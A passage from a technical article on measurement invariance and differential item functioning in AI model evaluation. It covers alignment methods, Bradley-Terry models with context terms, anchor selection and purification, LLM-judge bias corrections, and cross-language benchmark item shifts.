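|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 5 |
| Clarity | 5 | 5 |
| Tone | 5 | 4 |

If accuracy and clarity are the anchors, quality is the same in both contexts and judges are a point harsher about tone for experts. If tone is the anchor, quality is a point lower for experts and judges are a point more generous about accuracy and clarity. Both accounts fit the ratings equally well, so the evaluator needs a reason from outside the data to trust the anchors. Simulation results are mixed on whether partial invariance is good enough for comparing averages, and Leitgöb and colleagues side with a recent simulation that suggests it is. With three or more contexts, the anchors may also differ from one comparison to the next. Accuracy and clarity might link beginners to experts while clarity and tone link beginners to children, so "quality" would mean something slightly different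 in each comparison.

The alignment method automates the search for what stays the same. It starts from the configural version, with quality set to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every context. The analyst can give context g any other mean α_g and variance ψ_g without affecting the fit, as long as each original loading λ₀ and intercept ν₀ changes to match:

λ = λ₀ / √ψ_g

ν = ν₀ − α_g λ₀ / √ψ_g

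The software chooses the means and variances that make the loadings and intercepts most alike across contexts. Its penalty for a difference grows roughly with the square root of the difference, so four differences of 0.25 add about twice as much penalty as a single difference of 1. This favors solutions in which most parameters agree and a few differ widely. The software then tests each parameter and flags those that differ significantly from the rest. In the example, alignment would indicate that only tone had shifted, because the other explanation requires two shifts.

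That conclusion is right only if the simplest account is true. Leitgöb and colleagues, who include the method's inventors, say that alignment always chooses the solution with the least non-invariance, even when the data came from a more complicated process. It would therefore give the wrong answer if judges really did become more generous about accuracy and clarity. As a rule of thumb, they expect alignment to work when fewer than 20% of the parameters differ, though they add that the percentage isn't really the deciding factor.

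Cintron, Matthay and McCoach (2023), in *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, allowed up to 25% of parameters to be flagged as non-invariant. They tested an eight-question depression scale on 30,215 American adults in 16 groups, defined by combinations of age, gender, race and education. Alignment flagged 5% of the intercepts and 24% of the loadings, so the scale passed. With a limit of 20%, the loadings would have failed if judged separately, but the loadings and intercepts combined would have passed, at 14%. Combining user characteristics also produces many groups, since four levels of expertise, three age groups, two purposes and two languages make 48 contexts.

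Another approach allows every parameter to differ a little. The analyst assumes that differences between groups are spread around zero with a small variance, such as 0.01, which keeps about 95% of them within 0.2 of zero. Zercher and colleagues tried this on three survey questions about universalism, a value that covers equality, tolerance and care for nature. Their 90 groups came from 15 countries in six rounds of a survey. They could compare the averages of 37 groups with the exact method and 73 with the approximate one. Both analyses used the same answers, so the tolerance an evaluator chooses can determine which contexts count as comparable.

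### When a ranking can reverse

Knowing which of two AI models is better requires much less than knowing by how much. Suppose that A and B have qualities q_A and q_B, and that any shift in the judges' ratings applies equally to both. The expected difference between their ratings on criterion c in context g is

(ν_cg + λ_cg q_A) − (ν_cg + λ_cg q_B) = λ_cg (q_A − q_B)

If the loading is positive and A is the better model, A is ahead. If the evaluator adds up the criteria using positive weights w_cg, A's overall lead is

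(q_A − q_B) × Σ_c w_cg λ_cg

The sum is positive whatever the exact weights and loadings are, even if they differ between contexts. A is therefore ahead in every context, whether or not metric and scalar invariance hold. A low loading can shrink A's lead enough for B to come first by chance in a small sample, but more ratings would correct that.

If a reversal persists as the data grow, at least one assumption must be wrong. Quality may have more than one dimension, or a shift may apply to only some AI models. For example, a judge who hears that the user is a beginner might add points for length, even where it doesn't help, and so raise the scores of only the models that write long answers. Or the models' real standing may have changed, because they rewrote their answers for the user or because the same answer is worth more to one user than to another. A loading that turned negative would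 also reverse the order, but then answers that count as better in one context would count as worse in the other, and it would be hard to say that both contexts measure the same construct.

Preferences can reverse between user contexts when judges weight two dimensions differently. For example, judges might all give response A a 6 for accuracy and a 4 for readability, and give response B the reverse. If they weight accuracy at 0.3 and readability at 0.7 for beginners, but accuracy at 0.8 and readability at 0.2 for experts, they will prefer B for beginners and A for experts.

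| AI model | Accuracy | Readability | Overall for beginners | Overall for experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

If accuracy has weight w, A's lead is 4w − 2, so the order changes when w passes 0.5. The accuracy and readability ratings are the same for both kinds of user, so a ranking on either criterion alone would hold in both contexts, and only the overall ranking reverses. The personas in the study by Itzhak and colleagues came with weights of this kind.

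Ratings on separate criteria help to tell the causes apart. If judges see the same answers in both contexts, rewriting can't explain a change in the verdict. If their ratings on each criterion stay the same while the overall verdict reverses, they are probably weighting the criteria differently. If one AI model's ratings rise on every criterion, the judge may have developed a bias towards it, or its answers may suit the new user better. Distinguishing between those two explanations requires evidence other than the ratings, such as whether users managed to do what they had asked about.

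For pairwise votes, the no-reversal result applies to a single pair of answers but not always to win rates over many prompts. Suppose model A's answer is better by one unit on 70% of prompts and model B's is better by four units on the other 30%. Suppose also that the odds of a voter picking the better answer are exp(λ × difference), where λ is the loading for the voter's group. Experts with a loading of 3 notice nearly every difference, so A wins 67% of their votes. Beginners with a loading of 0.2 notice mainly the large differences, so A wins only 48% of theirs. The two groups have the same idea of quality but still rank the models differently. An evaluator who finds a reversal in win rates should check whether it also appears within individual prompts, where a difference in loadings can't cause one.

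### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Most researchers who compare groups never run these tests. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* cites a review of 97 articles in two journals. Those articles mentioned invariance for only 40 of their 918 comparisons of averages. Some methodologists see this as a serious failing. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". Others think researchers give the tests too much weight. The two sides have argued for a decade, mostly over international surveys of values.

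The political scientist Christian Welzel, a leading critic, objected in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016) to judging a measure mainly by its internal coherence, meaning how closely its items correlate with one another. He argued that this leads researchers to reject measures that are strongly linked to the outside variables they ought to predict. In a 2021 article, he and his colleagues added that many failures of invariance are artifacts of arithmetic, and they repeated the argument in *Against the Mainstream* (2023). When a group's average is near the top or bottom of a survey scale, its answers have little room to vary, so the items correlate less even if everyone understands them the same way.

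This also applies to AI responses. Suppose 95% of answers pass an accuracy check and 50% pass a clarity check. Even if every clear answer is also accurate, the correlation between the two checks can't exceed 0.23. If harder prompts lower the accuracy pass rate to 50%, the correlation can reach 1. A factor analysis could therefore produce different loadings for easy and hard prompts even if the judges applied identical standards to both.

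Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories already exist. These models treat each rating as a range on a continuous scale, so they don't assume that the distance from 6 to 7 is the same as from 3 to 4. This answers much of the objection if evaluators use such models and enough ratings fall below the maximum.

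The no-reversal result for average ratings can also fail when the scale has a ceiling. Suppose a strict judge gives A a 4 on every prompt, and gives B a 2 on half the prompts and a 7 on the rest. B leads by 4.5 to 4. A lenient judge adds two points to every rating but can't go above 7, so A gets 6 and B averages 5.5. The order reverses even though both judges rate the same construct and differ only in leniency.

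Welzel and colleagues also argue that some measures are indexes, which their makers define by their parts. Bratt's example is alcohol consumption, which is the sum of what someone drinks, whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. The parts of an index don't need to correlate, so a factor model is the wrong test for it. Meuleman and colleagues respond that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical reason for treating values this way. This objection has less force for a scoring rubric, because an evaluator who announces that the overall score is half accuracy and half clarity has defined an index. Its fixed weights rule out the reversal in the accuracy and readability example. But judges still have to score each part the same way in every context, and a vote for the answer that is "better overall" isn't such an index, because each judge chooses the weights.

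The argument from correlations with outside variables applies less well here. An evaluator might show that quality scores predict whether users finish their tasks, both among beginners and among experts. Adding a point to every expert score would leave both correlations unchanged but make the comparison of the two groups' averages wrong by a point. Meuleman and colleagues object more generally that validating scores against outside variables already assumes the scores are comparable. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues accept that relying narrowly on factor analysis can mislead, but agree that expected correlations don't exclude bias. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a later commentary on a 2025 article, accepts that invariance shouldn't be a gatekeeper but still questions using correlations with external indices.

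The statisticians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke criticise the tests on different grounds. Bratt quotes their view that testing "should not replace the difficult non-statistical task of demonstrating measurement equivalence". *To Check or Not to Check?* calls invariance neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. It is unnecessary because items may work differently between groups for good reasons. For example, tone may matter more to a bereaved user than to a programmer, and an evaluator who dropped tone because it failed the test would stop measuring something that bereaved users need. This argument is persuasive for a broad construct like helpfulness, but not for factual accuracy.

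Invariance isn't sufficient because the test can't detect an influence that moves every item equally. Bratt found an example in the European Social Survey. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with self-completed questionnaires, and reported trust in those countries fell sharply before recovering in the next round. Countries that kept their interviewers saw no such fall. The alignment method still flagged only 6.9% of the parameters for social trust as non-invariant in that round, fewer than in the round before (7.6%) or after (11.4%). A judge who takes a point off every criterion for vulnerable users would also pass the test.

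Bratt also checked whether the more elaborate methods change the results. Across countries, simple averages of the trust questions correlated at 0.98 or higher with scores from alignment. An evaluator could reasonably publish simple averages after a similar check. But the correlation for Belgium's political trust over time was only 0.79, and the confidence intervals for the simple averages were too narrow. Comparing the two methods also can't reveal a bias that affects both, such as the one from the change of questionnaire.

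Funder and Gardiner, whom Bratt also quotes, worry about incentives. Researchers who collect data in several countries risk criticism for non-invariance, while those who survey only their own campus avoid it. AI evaluations could have the same problem. A leaderboard that collects votes in only one language can't fail an invariance test across languages, but that doesn't make its scores safer to apply to speakers of other languages.

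How much invariance matters also depends on how people use the scores. *The mismeasure of culture*, the abstract of a talk, traces the concern with invariance to fairness in high-stakes selection of individuals. It argues that measures of culture can do without invariance if they show external validity for groups. Some uses of preference evaluations are closer to selecting individuals than to measuring culture. If a company releases an AI model only when its safety score is at least 5 for every kind of user, a one-point shift in the judge's standard for one group can block a safe model or let through an unsafe one.

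## Finding which models or prompts behave differently between contexts

If beginners and experts rank ten chatbots differently, an evaluator will want to know which chatbots account for the difference. Makers of school tests face the same problem when two groups of pupils get different results and only a few questions, such as one about baseball, may be the cause. Their methods for detecting differential item functioning (DIF) also work on votes, with AI models or prompts in place of questions.

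### Matching pupils on a school test

*A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains how Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test maker, checks questions for differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF when people from different groups have about the same knowledge and skill but perform substantially differently on it. To compare people with similar knowledge and skill, ETS matches them by total test score.

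In *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs does this for a 31-question maths test that 755 female and 745 male students took. He sorts the students into ten bands by total score and compares male and female students' odds of a correct answer within each band. The table shows four of the questions. An odds ratio above 1 means that male students did better on that question than female students with similar totals.

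| Question | Female students correct | Male students correct | Odds ratio after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47.0% | 54.6% | 1.24 |
| 12 | 79.1% | 76.0% | 0.65 |
| 20 | 16.4% | 27.8% | 1.86 |
| 21 | 57.4% | 69.5% | 1.69 |

On question 8, the male students led by almost eight points, but after matching, the difference was small enough for chance to explain it. On question 12, the groups were only three points apart, but matching made the difference larger, and chance is unlikely to explain it.

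To combine the ten bands into one odds ratio, Briggs uses a method that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for studies of disease. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discussed its use on test questions. In band k, let a_k and b_k be the numbers of male students who got the question right and wrong, let c_k and d_k be the same for female students, and let n_k be the total. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

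OR = Σ (a_k d_k / n_k) / Σ (b_k c_k / n_k)

It should be close to 1 if students with the same total do equally well on the question. ETS converts it to a scale on which zero means no difference:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(OR)

Zieky gives the rules by which ETS then sorts questions into three categories:

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A | Δ is not significantly different from zero, or its size is below 1.0 |
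| B | Everything that is in neither A nor C |
| C | The size of Δ is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0 |

Questions 12, 20 and 21 fall into category B, and the other 28 into A. ETS prefers questions from category A. It allows a question from C only if the test needs it and reviewers agree that the difference isn't unfair.

Reviewers have to make that judgment because DIF doesn't prove bias. In Zieky's example, women taking a nursing exam may do better than matched men on a question about breast cancer, but the question is fair if every nurse ought to know the answer. DIF can also come from poor matching. If a maths test is mostly algebra, two students with the same total are about equally good at algebra but perhaps not at geometry, so the few geometry questions may show DIF without being unfair. Similarly, if a leaderboard consists mostly of coding prompts, its few health prompts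 could show DIF because the models were matched mainly on coding.

### Differences that depend on ability

DIF is uniform when a question is harder for one group at every level of ability. It is non-uniform when the size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depends on ability. The table gives the chance of a correct answer on two imaginary questions, calculated from curves in Briggs's tutorial.

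| Ability | Uniform DIF: group 1 / group 2 | Non-uniform DIF: group 1 / group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below average | 23% / 10% | 18% / 35% |
| Average | 50% / 28% | 50% / 50% |
| One unit above average | 77% / 56% | 82% / 65% |

The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss the non-uniform case completely. Group 1's odds of a correct answer are 2.46 times group 2's among the strong students and 0.41 times among the weak ones. If both groups have equal numbers at each level, the combined odds ratio is exactly 1.

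Logistic regression can detect both kinds:

log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × group + β₃ × ability × group

The coefficient β₂ measures uniform DIF and β₃ measures non-uniform DIF. The analyst first fits the formula with ability alone, then adds the group term, then the product term, checking after each addition whether the fit improves more than expected by chance. For question 20 of the maths test, adding the group term improved the fit by 18.5 on the chi-square scale, above the usual threshold of 3.84. Adding the product term improved it by 0.002, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF.

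Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a help page for psychometric software, suggests comparing the Mantel-Haenszel estimate with the estimate from a Rasch model as a further check. The two estimates weight students at different levels differently, so if they disagree, the DIF is probably non-uniform.

### A worked example with votes

A vote has no total score to match on. If the AI models are the items, the natural thing to hold fixed is the opponent, since a model's chance of winning depends on which model it faces. Suppose beginners and experts each compare model A with two others:

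| Opponent | A's wins with beginners | A's wins with experts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 1.83 |
| C | 70 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 1.83 |

Against B, the odds ratio is (60 × 55) / (40 × 45). Each row has 200 votes in total, so the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

OR = (60×55/200 + 70×44/200) / (40×45/200 + 30×56/200) = 31.9 / 17.4 = 1.83

This is about the same size as the difference on question 20 of the maths test. Δ is −1.42, which is in category B, and the p-value is about 0.005. But with 400 votes, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.22 to 2.75, which spans all three categories.

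Odds ratios are also hard to explain to people who don't use them. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) says that ETS uses Mantel-Haenszel to detect DIF and standardization to describe it. Standardization averages the differences in percentages across the matched levels. For model A, the differences are 15 and 14 percentage points, so an evaluator could report that A's win rate is 14.5 points lower with experts.

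The ETS categories are too lenient for a leaderboard. In Winsteps' conversion, category B starts at a shift of 0.43 in log-odds and C at 0.64, or about 74 and 111 Elo points. A shift of 70 points would count as negligible, although only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. The categories make more sense for a school test, where each question is one of dozens and a small shift barely affects anyone's total. On a leaderboard, each item is a model, and its score is itself the result. Even for school tests, Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the rule for category C often misses DIF in large samples.

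The separate odds ratios are worth checking first, because combining them can hide differences. If experts differed from beginners only in liking B more, A's odds ratio would be above 1 against B but equal to 1 against C. Unequal ratios can also mean that one group votes more decisively. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time with beginners and 69% with experts, but beats C 40% of the time with beginners and 31% with experts. The odds ratios are then about 0.67 and 1.5, and with equal numbers of votes they combine to 1. Both groups rank the three models in the same order, but the experts' gaps are larger, which is the difference in loadings described in the previous section.

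When the same judges compare the same two responses with and without a user's context, as in some of the experiments with LLM judges, the evaluator can pair each judge's two votes. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is then the number of verdicts that switched away from A divided by the number that switched to A. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons without the context and 45 with it, because 25 verdicts switched away from A and 10 switched to it. The odds ratio is 2.5, and the p-value is 0.011. Treating the two sets of votes as unrelated would give a p-value of 0.034, so pairing makes the test more sensitive without requiring more votes.

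### Adding the context to the Bradley-Terry model

With dozens of models, testing each against every opponent becomes unwieldy. An evaluator can instead add a term for each model in each context to the Bradley-Terry formula:

logit P(i beats j in c) = (s_i + d_ic) − (s_j + d_jc)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, s_i is model i's score in a reference context, and d_ic is the change in its score in context c. If every d is zero, one pooled ranking fits all contexts. To test this, the evaluator fits the votes with and without the d terms and calculates

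G² = 2 × (log-likelihood with d − log-likelihood without d)

Adding terms always improves the fit a little, even if only by chance. To account for this, the evaluator compares G² with a chi-square distribution with (n − 1)(C − 1) degrees of freedom, where n is the number of models and C is the number of contexts.

In the example with models A, B and C, the pooled model predicts the same win rates for A in both groups, 52.5% against B and 63% against C. Giving each group its own scores improves the fit by G² = 8.75. This exceeds the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, so the evaluator would reject the pooled ranking (p = 0.013). A simpler version, in which only A's score differs between the groups (by 0.61), fits these votes equally well.

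This test has the same weakness in large samples as the chi-square test of factor models. With Arena's nine million votes, it would reject the pooled ranking over trivial shifts, so the size of each d matters more than the p-value. The test also assumes that votes are independent. Votes from the same person reflect the same tastes, so when each person casts many votes, the test can make a difference seem more certain than it is. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews models that account for this, for instance by giving each judge random deviations from the average scores.

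Cattelan also points out that a user trait, such as age, can't enter the formula by itself. Like a judge's leniency, it cancels out unless it changes some models' scores more than others'.

Her main example is a survey in which 303 Viennese students compared six foreign universities for a semester abroad. Her analysis includes a term for speaking French that applies only to the university in Paris, and similar terms for the other languages. By her estimates, a management student who speaks English but not French would prefer London to Paris 71% of the time and Paris to London 19% of the time, with no preference otherwise. If the student also speaks French, the figures become 46% for London and 41% for Paris. This large difference between groups isn't a flaw in the survey, because speaking French is a good reason to rate Paris higher.

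### Testing individual prompts

The same approach can find prompts on which two groups disagree unusually strongly. Suppose many beginners and experts judge the same responses from models A and B to a set of prompts. Then

log-odds(A wins on prompt p in context c) = a_p + g_c + e_pc

Here a_p is how strongly beginners prefer A on prompt p, g_c is how much the group in context c differs from beginners across all prompts, and e_pc is any further difference on prompt p. If experts' odds of choosing A are half the beginners' odds on most prompts but a tenth on a prompt about drug doses, g is −0.69 and e for that prompt is −1.61. The general shift might come from A's style, which experts dislike on every prompt. The extra shift is a reason to check A's answer about drug doses for a mistake that beginners would miss.

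Testing whether a single prompt behaves differently between groups takes many votes on that prompt. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in model A's win rate from 60% to 45%, an evaluator needs about 170 votes per group. Testing 100 prompts at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms even if none of them behaved differently. An arena where nearly every prompt is new gets too few votes per prompt for this test, but the evaluator can group prompts by topic and test the topics.

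### Trees that search for the relevant traits

All these tests require the evaluator to choose the groups in advance. When the data include each voter's age, expertise, language and purpose, there are too many possible groups to test one by one. A Bradley-Terry tree instead searches for the traits and cut-off points that separate people with different rankings. Cattelan describes the method, which Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis proposed in 2011.

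The software first fits one ranking to all the votes. It then sorts the voters by each trait and checks whether the ranking's prediction errors follow a pattern. If a trait shows a significant pattern, the software splits the voters at the cut-off that best separates them, fits a new ranking to each group and repeats the search there. It stops when no trait shows a significant pattern or the groups become too small.

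Suppose A wins 110 of 200 votes against B, each from a different person. The pooled model predicts that A wins 55% of the time, so each win is 0.45 above the prediction and each loss is 0.55 below it. If age doesn't matter, these errors should roughly cancel within each age group. But if A wins 65 of 100 votes from people under 40 and 45 of 100 from people 40 and over, the errors add up to +10 in the younger group and −10 in the older one.

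If the evaluator had chosen 40 as the cut-off before seeing the data, the p-value would be about 0.005. If the software chose it because the imbalance was largest there, correcting for all the other ages it could have chosen raises the p-value to about 0.035. Correcting for the three other traits the software also searched raises it to about 0.14, and the tree wouldn't split. A wide search therefore needs more votes than a test of one well-chosen group. Cattelan warns that the analyst has to set the significance level and minimum group size carefully, or the tree will split on noise.

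Small groups can also give a model an absurdly high score if it has won all of its few contests, as happened in Arena's language rankings. The software described in *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) prevents this by adding imaginary contests against a hypothetical opponent, which pull the scores slightly closer together and keep them finite. It can build trees from full rankings as well as pairs, and can split by the setting of a comparison as well as by the judge's traits.

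Trees can sort datasets and prompts as well as people. Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, compared 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 datasets, treating each dataset as a round of contests in which the more accurate algorithm wins. They used trees to group datasets by their characteristics and to predict which algorithms would do well on a new dataset without running them. An evaluator of chatbots could group prompts in the same way, by topic, length or language.

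It's best to give the tree the traits of both prompts and voters, so that it doesn't split on age when the prompt's topic explains the difference. If nobody recorded the relevant trait, the tree can't split on it, and Cattelan expects latent class models, which group people using only their choices, to do better.

### Models with a term for each judge

Differences between judges can look like differences between contexts, especially if each context has its own judges. For ratings, the standard correction is the many-facet Rasch model, which adds the judge's severity to the Rasch model from the first section. In the version that Katoch and colleagues use, the log-odds that AI model n gets a score of k and not k − 1 from judge r on prompt p are

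θ_n − δ_p − α_r − τ_k

Here θ is the model's quality, δ is the prompt's difficulty, α is the judge's severity, and τ is the difficulty of reaching score k from the score below. If the other terms add up to 1, a judge of average severity (α = 0) gives the higher of the two scores 73% of the time, while a judge with α = 1 gives it 50% of the time.

Estimating judges' severity requires them to rate some of the same models. If a strict judge rates only model A and a lenient one rates only model B on the same prompts, A could score low because its responses are worse or because its judge is stricter. If both judges rate both models, comparing their scores for the same model shows which judge is stricter.

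A judge's severity cancels out of pairwise votes, but its preference for particular models doesn't. Katoch and colleagues add a term for this preference to the Bradley-Terry model. The term works like d_ic, with the judge in place of the context. They assume that GPT-4, as a judge, has a special preference only for models from its own family, so the other models can serve as a baseline. Correcting for judge effects on MT-Bench reversed the order of about one in ten pairs of models.

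Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give each judge a separate score for every response. They split this score into two parts:

score = judge's sensitivity × consensus score + judge's own departure

The sensitivity is large for a judge who follows the panel's shared ranking decisively and small for one whose votes barely reflect it. Departures from that ranking show which responses a judge favours for other reasons. In one of the paper's examples, response A is correct but terse, and response B is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert picks A 62% of the time and two general-purpose judges each pick it 15% of the time, so A's pooled win rate is 31%. A difference in sensitivity can't explain this disagreement, because it would change the size of B's lead without reversing it. The expert's departure from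 the consensus records the reversal, but the consensus still puts B first, so the evaluator has to know to trust the expert on bugs.

### Why votes can't show which model moved

All these statistical models measure shifts relative to something else. Suppose three AI models have the scores in the second and third columns of the table, with model 1 set to zero in each context by convention. The other columns give three explanations of the change.

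| Model | Score with beginners | Score with experts | Shift if models 1 and 2 stayed the same | Shift if model 3 stayed the same | Shift if the average stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.27 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.27 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.53 |

Either model 3 fell by 0.8, or the other two rose by 0.8, or all three moved. Under each explanation, model 3 beats model 1 73% of the time with beginners and 55% with experts, and model 2 beats model 1 62% of the time with both. Adding the same amount to every d in one context doesn't change any comparison, so the explanations predict the same votes and no number of votes can decide between them.

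The choice of explanation changes how each model is classified under the ETS rules. Given enough votes, only model 3 would be in category C under the first explanation, while models 1 and 2 would be in C under the second. Under the third, model 3 would be in B and no model would be in C. Many programs set the average score to zero in every context, as Yu and colleagues do for every judge. Anyone who then subtracts one context's scores from another's assumes that the average model didn't change.

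The earlier conclusion that only A moved has the same gap, because B and C could each have risen by 0.61 with experts while A stayed the same. In the survey of students, the term for French speakers measures a rise in Paris's appeal only because the analysis assumes that speaking French doesn't change the appeal of the other five universities.

Some results don't depend on this choice. G² is the same under every explanation, so an evaluator can establish that something changed. The votes also show that model 3 leads model 2 by 0.5 with beginners and trails it by 0.3 with experts, which is enough for someone choosing between the two. But to find out whether model 3 serves experts worse than beginners, an evaluator needs an anchor, which is something they can assume behaves the same in both contexts.

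The same applies to separate leaderboards. Cattelan notes that two studies based on paired comparisons can be combined only if at least one item appears in both. Relying on a single shared item is risky. If the only anchor really rises by 0.3 in the second context, every other model will seem to have fallen by 0.3, or 52 Elo points. If there are five anchors and only one rises by 0.3, the error is 0.06, or 10 points.

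Ratings have the same problem. If all safety scores fall for vulnerable users, the many-facet Rasch model, like the factor model in the previous section, can't be used to tell whether the judge became stricter or the answers became less safe.

### Choosing anchors and the circularity of purification

As with rating criteria, the best reason to trust an anchor comes from outside the data. For factual accuracy, the anchor could be a pair of responses that are identical except that one contains a plain error, because the correct one is more accurate whoever the user is. It is harder to think of a response that is equally helpful to everyone.

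Without such knowledge, the analyst has to add an assumption. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls DIF detection ill-posed in this situation and recommends assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few items behave differently. One way to apply this assumption is a LASSO penalty, which grows with the total size of the shifts and sets many of them to exactly zero. In the example with three models, the total is 0.8 if only model 3 moved, 1.6 if the other two moved instead, and about 1.07 if the average stayed the same. The penalty therefore favors the explanation in which only model 3 moved. As with the alignment method in the previous section, this is correct only if the explanation with the smallest shifts is the true one.

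The older approach is purification. ETS matches people on their total score, removes any questions that show elevated DIF from that score, and matches people again on what is left. Other versions repeat these steps until the same questions are flagged twice in a row. Briggs describes a version that gives each flagged question a separate difficulty in each group and uses the remaining questions to link the groups. For votes, this would give a flagged AI model a separate score in each context, while the other models keep one score. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses a version for AI benchmarks that always runs for three rounds.

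Purification works well when most items behave the same in both contexts. Suppose two of six AI models fall by 0.9 with experts and the other four stay the same. The average shift is −0.3, so relative to that average, the four unchanged models seem to rise by 0.3 and the other two seem to fall by 0.6. An analyst who flags shifts larger than 0.43 in either direction removes the two that fell, uses the remaining four as anchors, and finds the correct shifts, 0 and −0.9, in the next round.

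Now suppose that four of the six models fall by 0.9 and two stay the same. The average shift is −0.6, so the two unchanged models seem to rise by 0.6 and the other four seem to fall by only 0.3. The analyst flags the two unchanged models and uses the four that moved as anchors. The next round shows no shift in the four anchors and a rise of 0.9 in the other two, so the procedure stops with a stable but wrong answer. The procedure is circular because it judges the models by a standard built from those same models, so it treats whatever shift most of them share as no change.

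This is a bigger worry for chatbots than for exam questions. Reviewers screen exam questions for fairness, and a typical flaw, such as a reference to baseball, affects only a few of them. But AI models share habits. If most models on a leaderboard write long explanations that beginners like and experts don't, most of their ratings could fall when experts judge them. Purification would then make it look as if the ratings of the few concise models had risen instead.

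Purification can also go wrong if the initial anchors are poor. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that the result may depend on those anchors and on whether the procedure adds or removes items. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of DIF methods, notes that a wrong anchor can hide DIF in some items and make others falsely appear to have it.

Even when most items are sound, purification doesn't always help. Zwick found that it increases DIF detection when most of the differences favour the same group, but can reduce it when they are balanced. This is probably because balanced differences already cancel in the total score, so removing questions makes the matching noisier but no fairer. Zwick still recommends purification when nothing is known about the pattern. A later simulation by Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), *An Investigation of the Efficacy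 of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, also found that purification doesn't always improve accuracy, contrary to a common assumption.

An analyst can avoid naming anchors by comparing pairs of items. In the example with three models, the gap between models 1 and 2 is the same in both contexts, while the gap between model 3 and each of them changes by 0.8. Models 1 and 2 therefore either moved by the same amount or didn't move, and model 3 moved relative to them. An analyst who reports the result this way claims only what the votes support and shows the evaluator where outside evidence would help most.

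An evaluator could get such evidence by also asking judges whether each response is good enough to use, which pairwise votes don't show. If experts approve of model 3's answers less often than beginners do, but approve of the other two models' answers as often as beginners do, then model 3 probably does worse with experts than with beginners. This assumes experts and beginners have the same standard for "good enough", which the evaluator would have to check with responses of known quality.

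## What these tests have found in AI benchmarks and judges

Most of the evidence on invariance in AI evaluation comes from questions with right answers, such as maths problems and multiple-choice exams. None of the studies below tests preference votes for DIF or measurement invariance across user contexts. The benchmark studies are still useful because they have answer keys, so differences in taste can't explain why a model gets a question right in English and wrong in Swahili. That explanation is hard to exclude with votes. Other studies test LLM judges by changing something that shouldn't affect a score and checking whether the score changes.

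### Questions that change in translation

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether questions keep their relative difficulty when translated. They gave 102 language models the same 250 school maths problems from the MGSM benchmark in 11 languages, and 103 models the same 400 exam questions from Global MMLU in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

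The researchers fitted a Rasch model separately in each language. A language model can be worse at everything in Swahili, so they used anchor questions to separate a general drop from a change in particular questions. They ranked the questions by difficulty in every language and chose as anchors the quarter whose ranks varied least. For MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 questions to test. They measured each question's shift relative to the anchors, so if the anchors are one unit harder in Swahili than in English, a question that is three units harder has a shift of two.

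| Benchmark | Tested questions with DIF relative to English | Range across languages | Average shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 |

These shifts are large. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, a shift of 1.14 changes that rate to either 76% or 24%. On the ETS scale, the same shift is about 2.7, well above the threshold for category C.

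The averages don't show the large differences between languages. On Global MMLU, five of the six languages had rates between 21% and 27%, but Swahili had 69%. The percentages leave out the anchors. If none of MGSM's anchors has DIF, an average of about 36% of all 250 problems have it.

As with purification, if translation made most problems harder by the same amount, those problems would become the anchors. Problems ranked near the top or bottom also have less room to change rank, so the anchors may include many very easy or very hard problems, whose difficulty is the hardest to estimate.

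Dhar and colleagues also estimated each question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones and corresponds to a loading in a factor model. Discrimination hardly carried over between languages. Its average rank correlation was about 0.10, compared with about 0.5 for difficulty. Noise doesn't seem to be the main reason, because when the researchers split the MGSM models into random halves and estimated discrimination within one language, the two halves correlated at 0.61. If loadings differ this much between languages, a given lead of one model over another may not mean the same thing in each. The researchers couldn't test this question by question, because they found no set of questions with stable discrimination to use as anchors.

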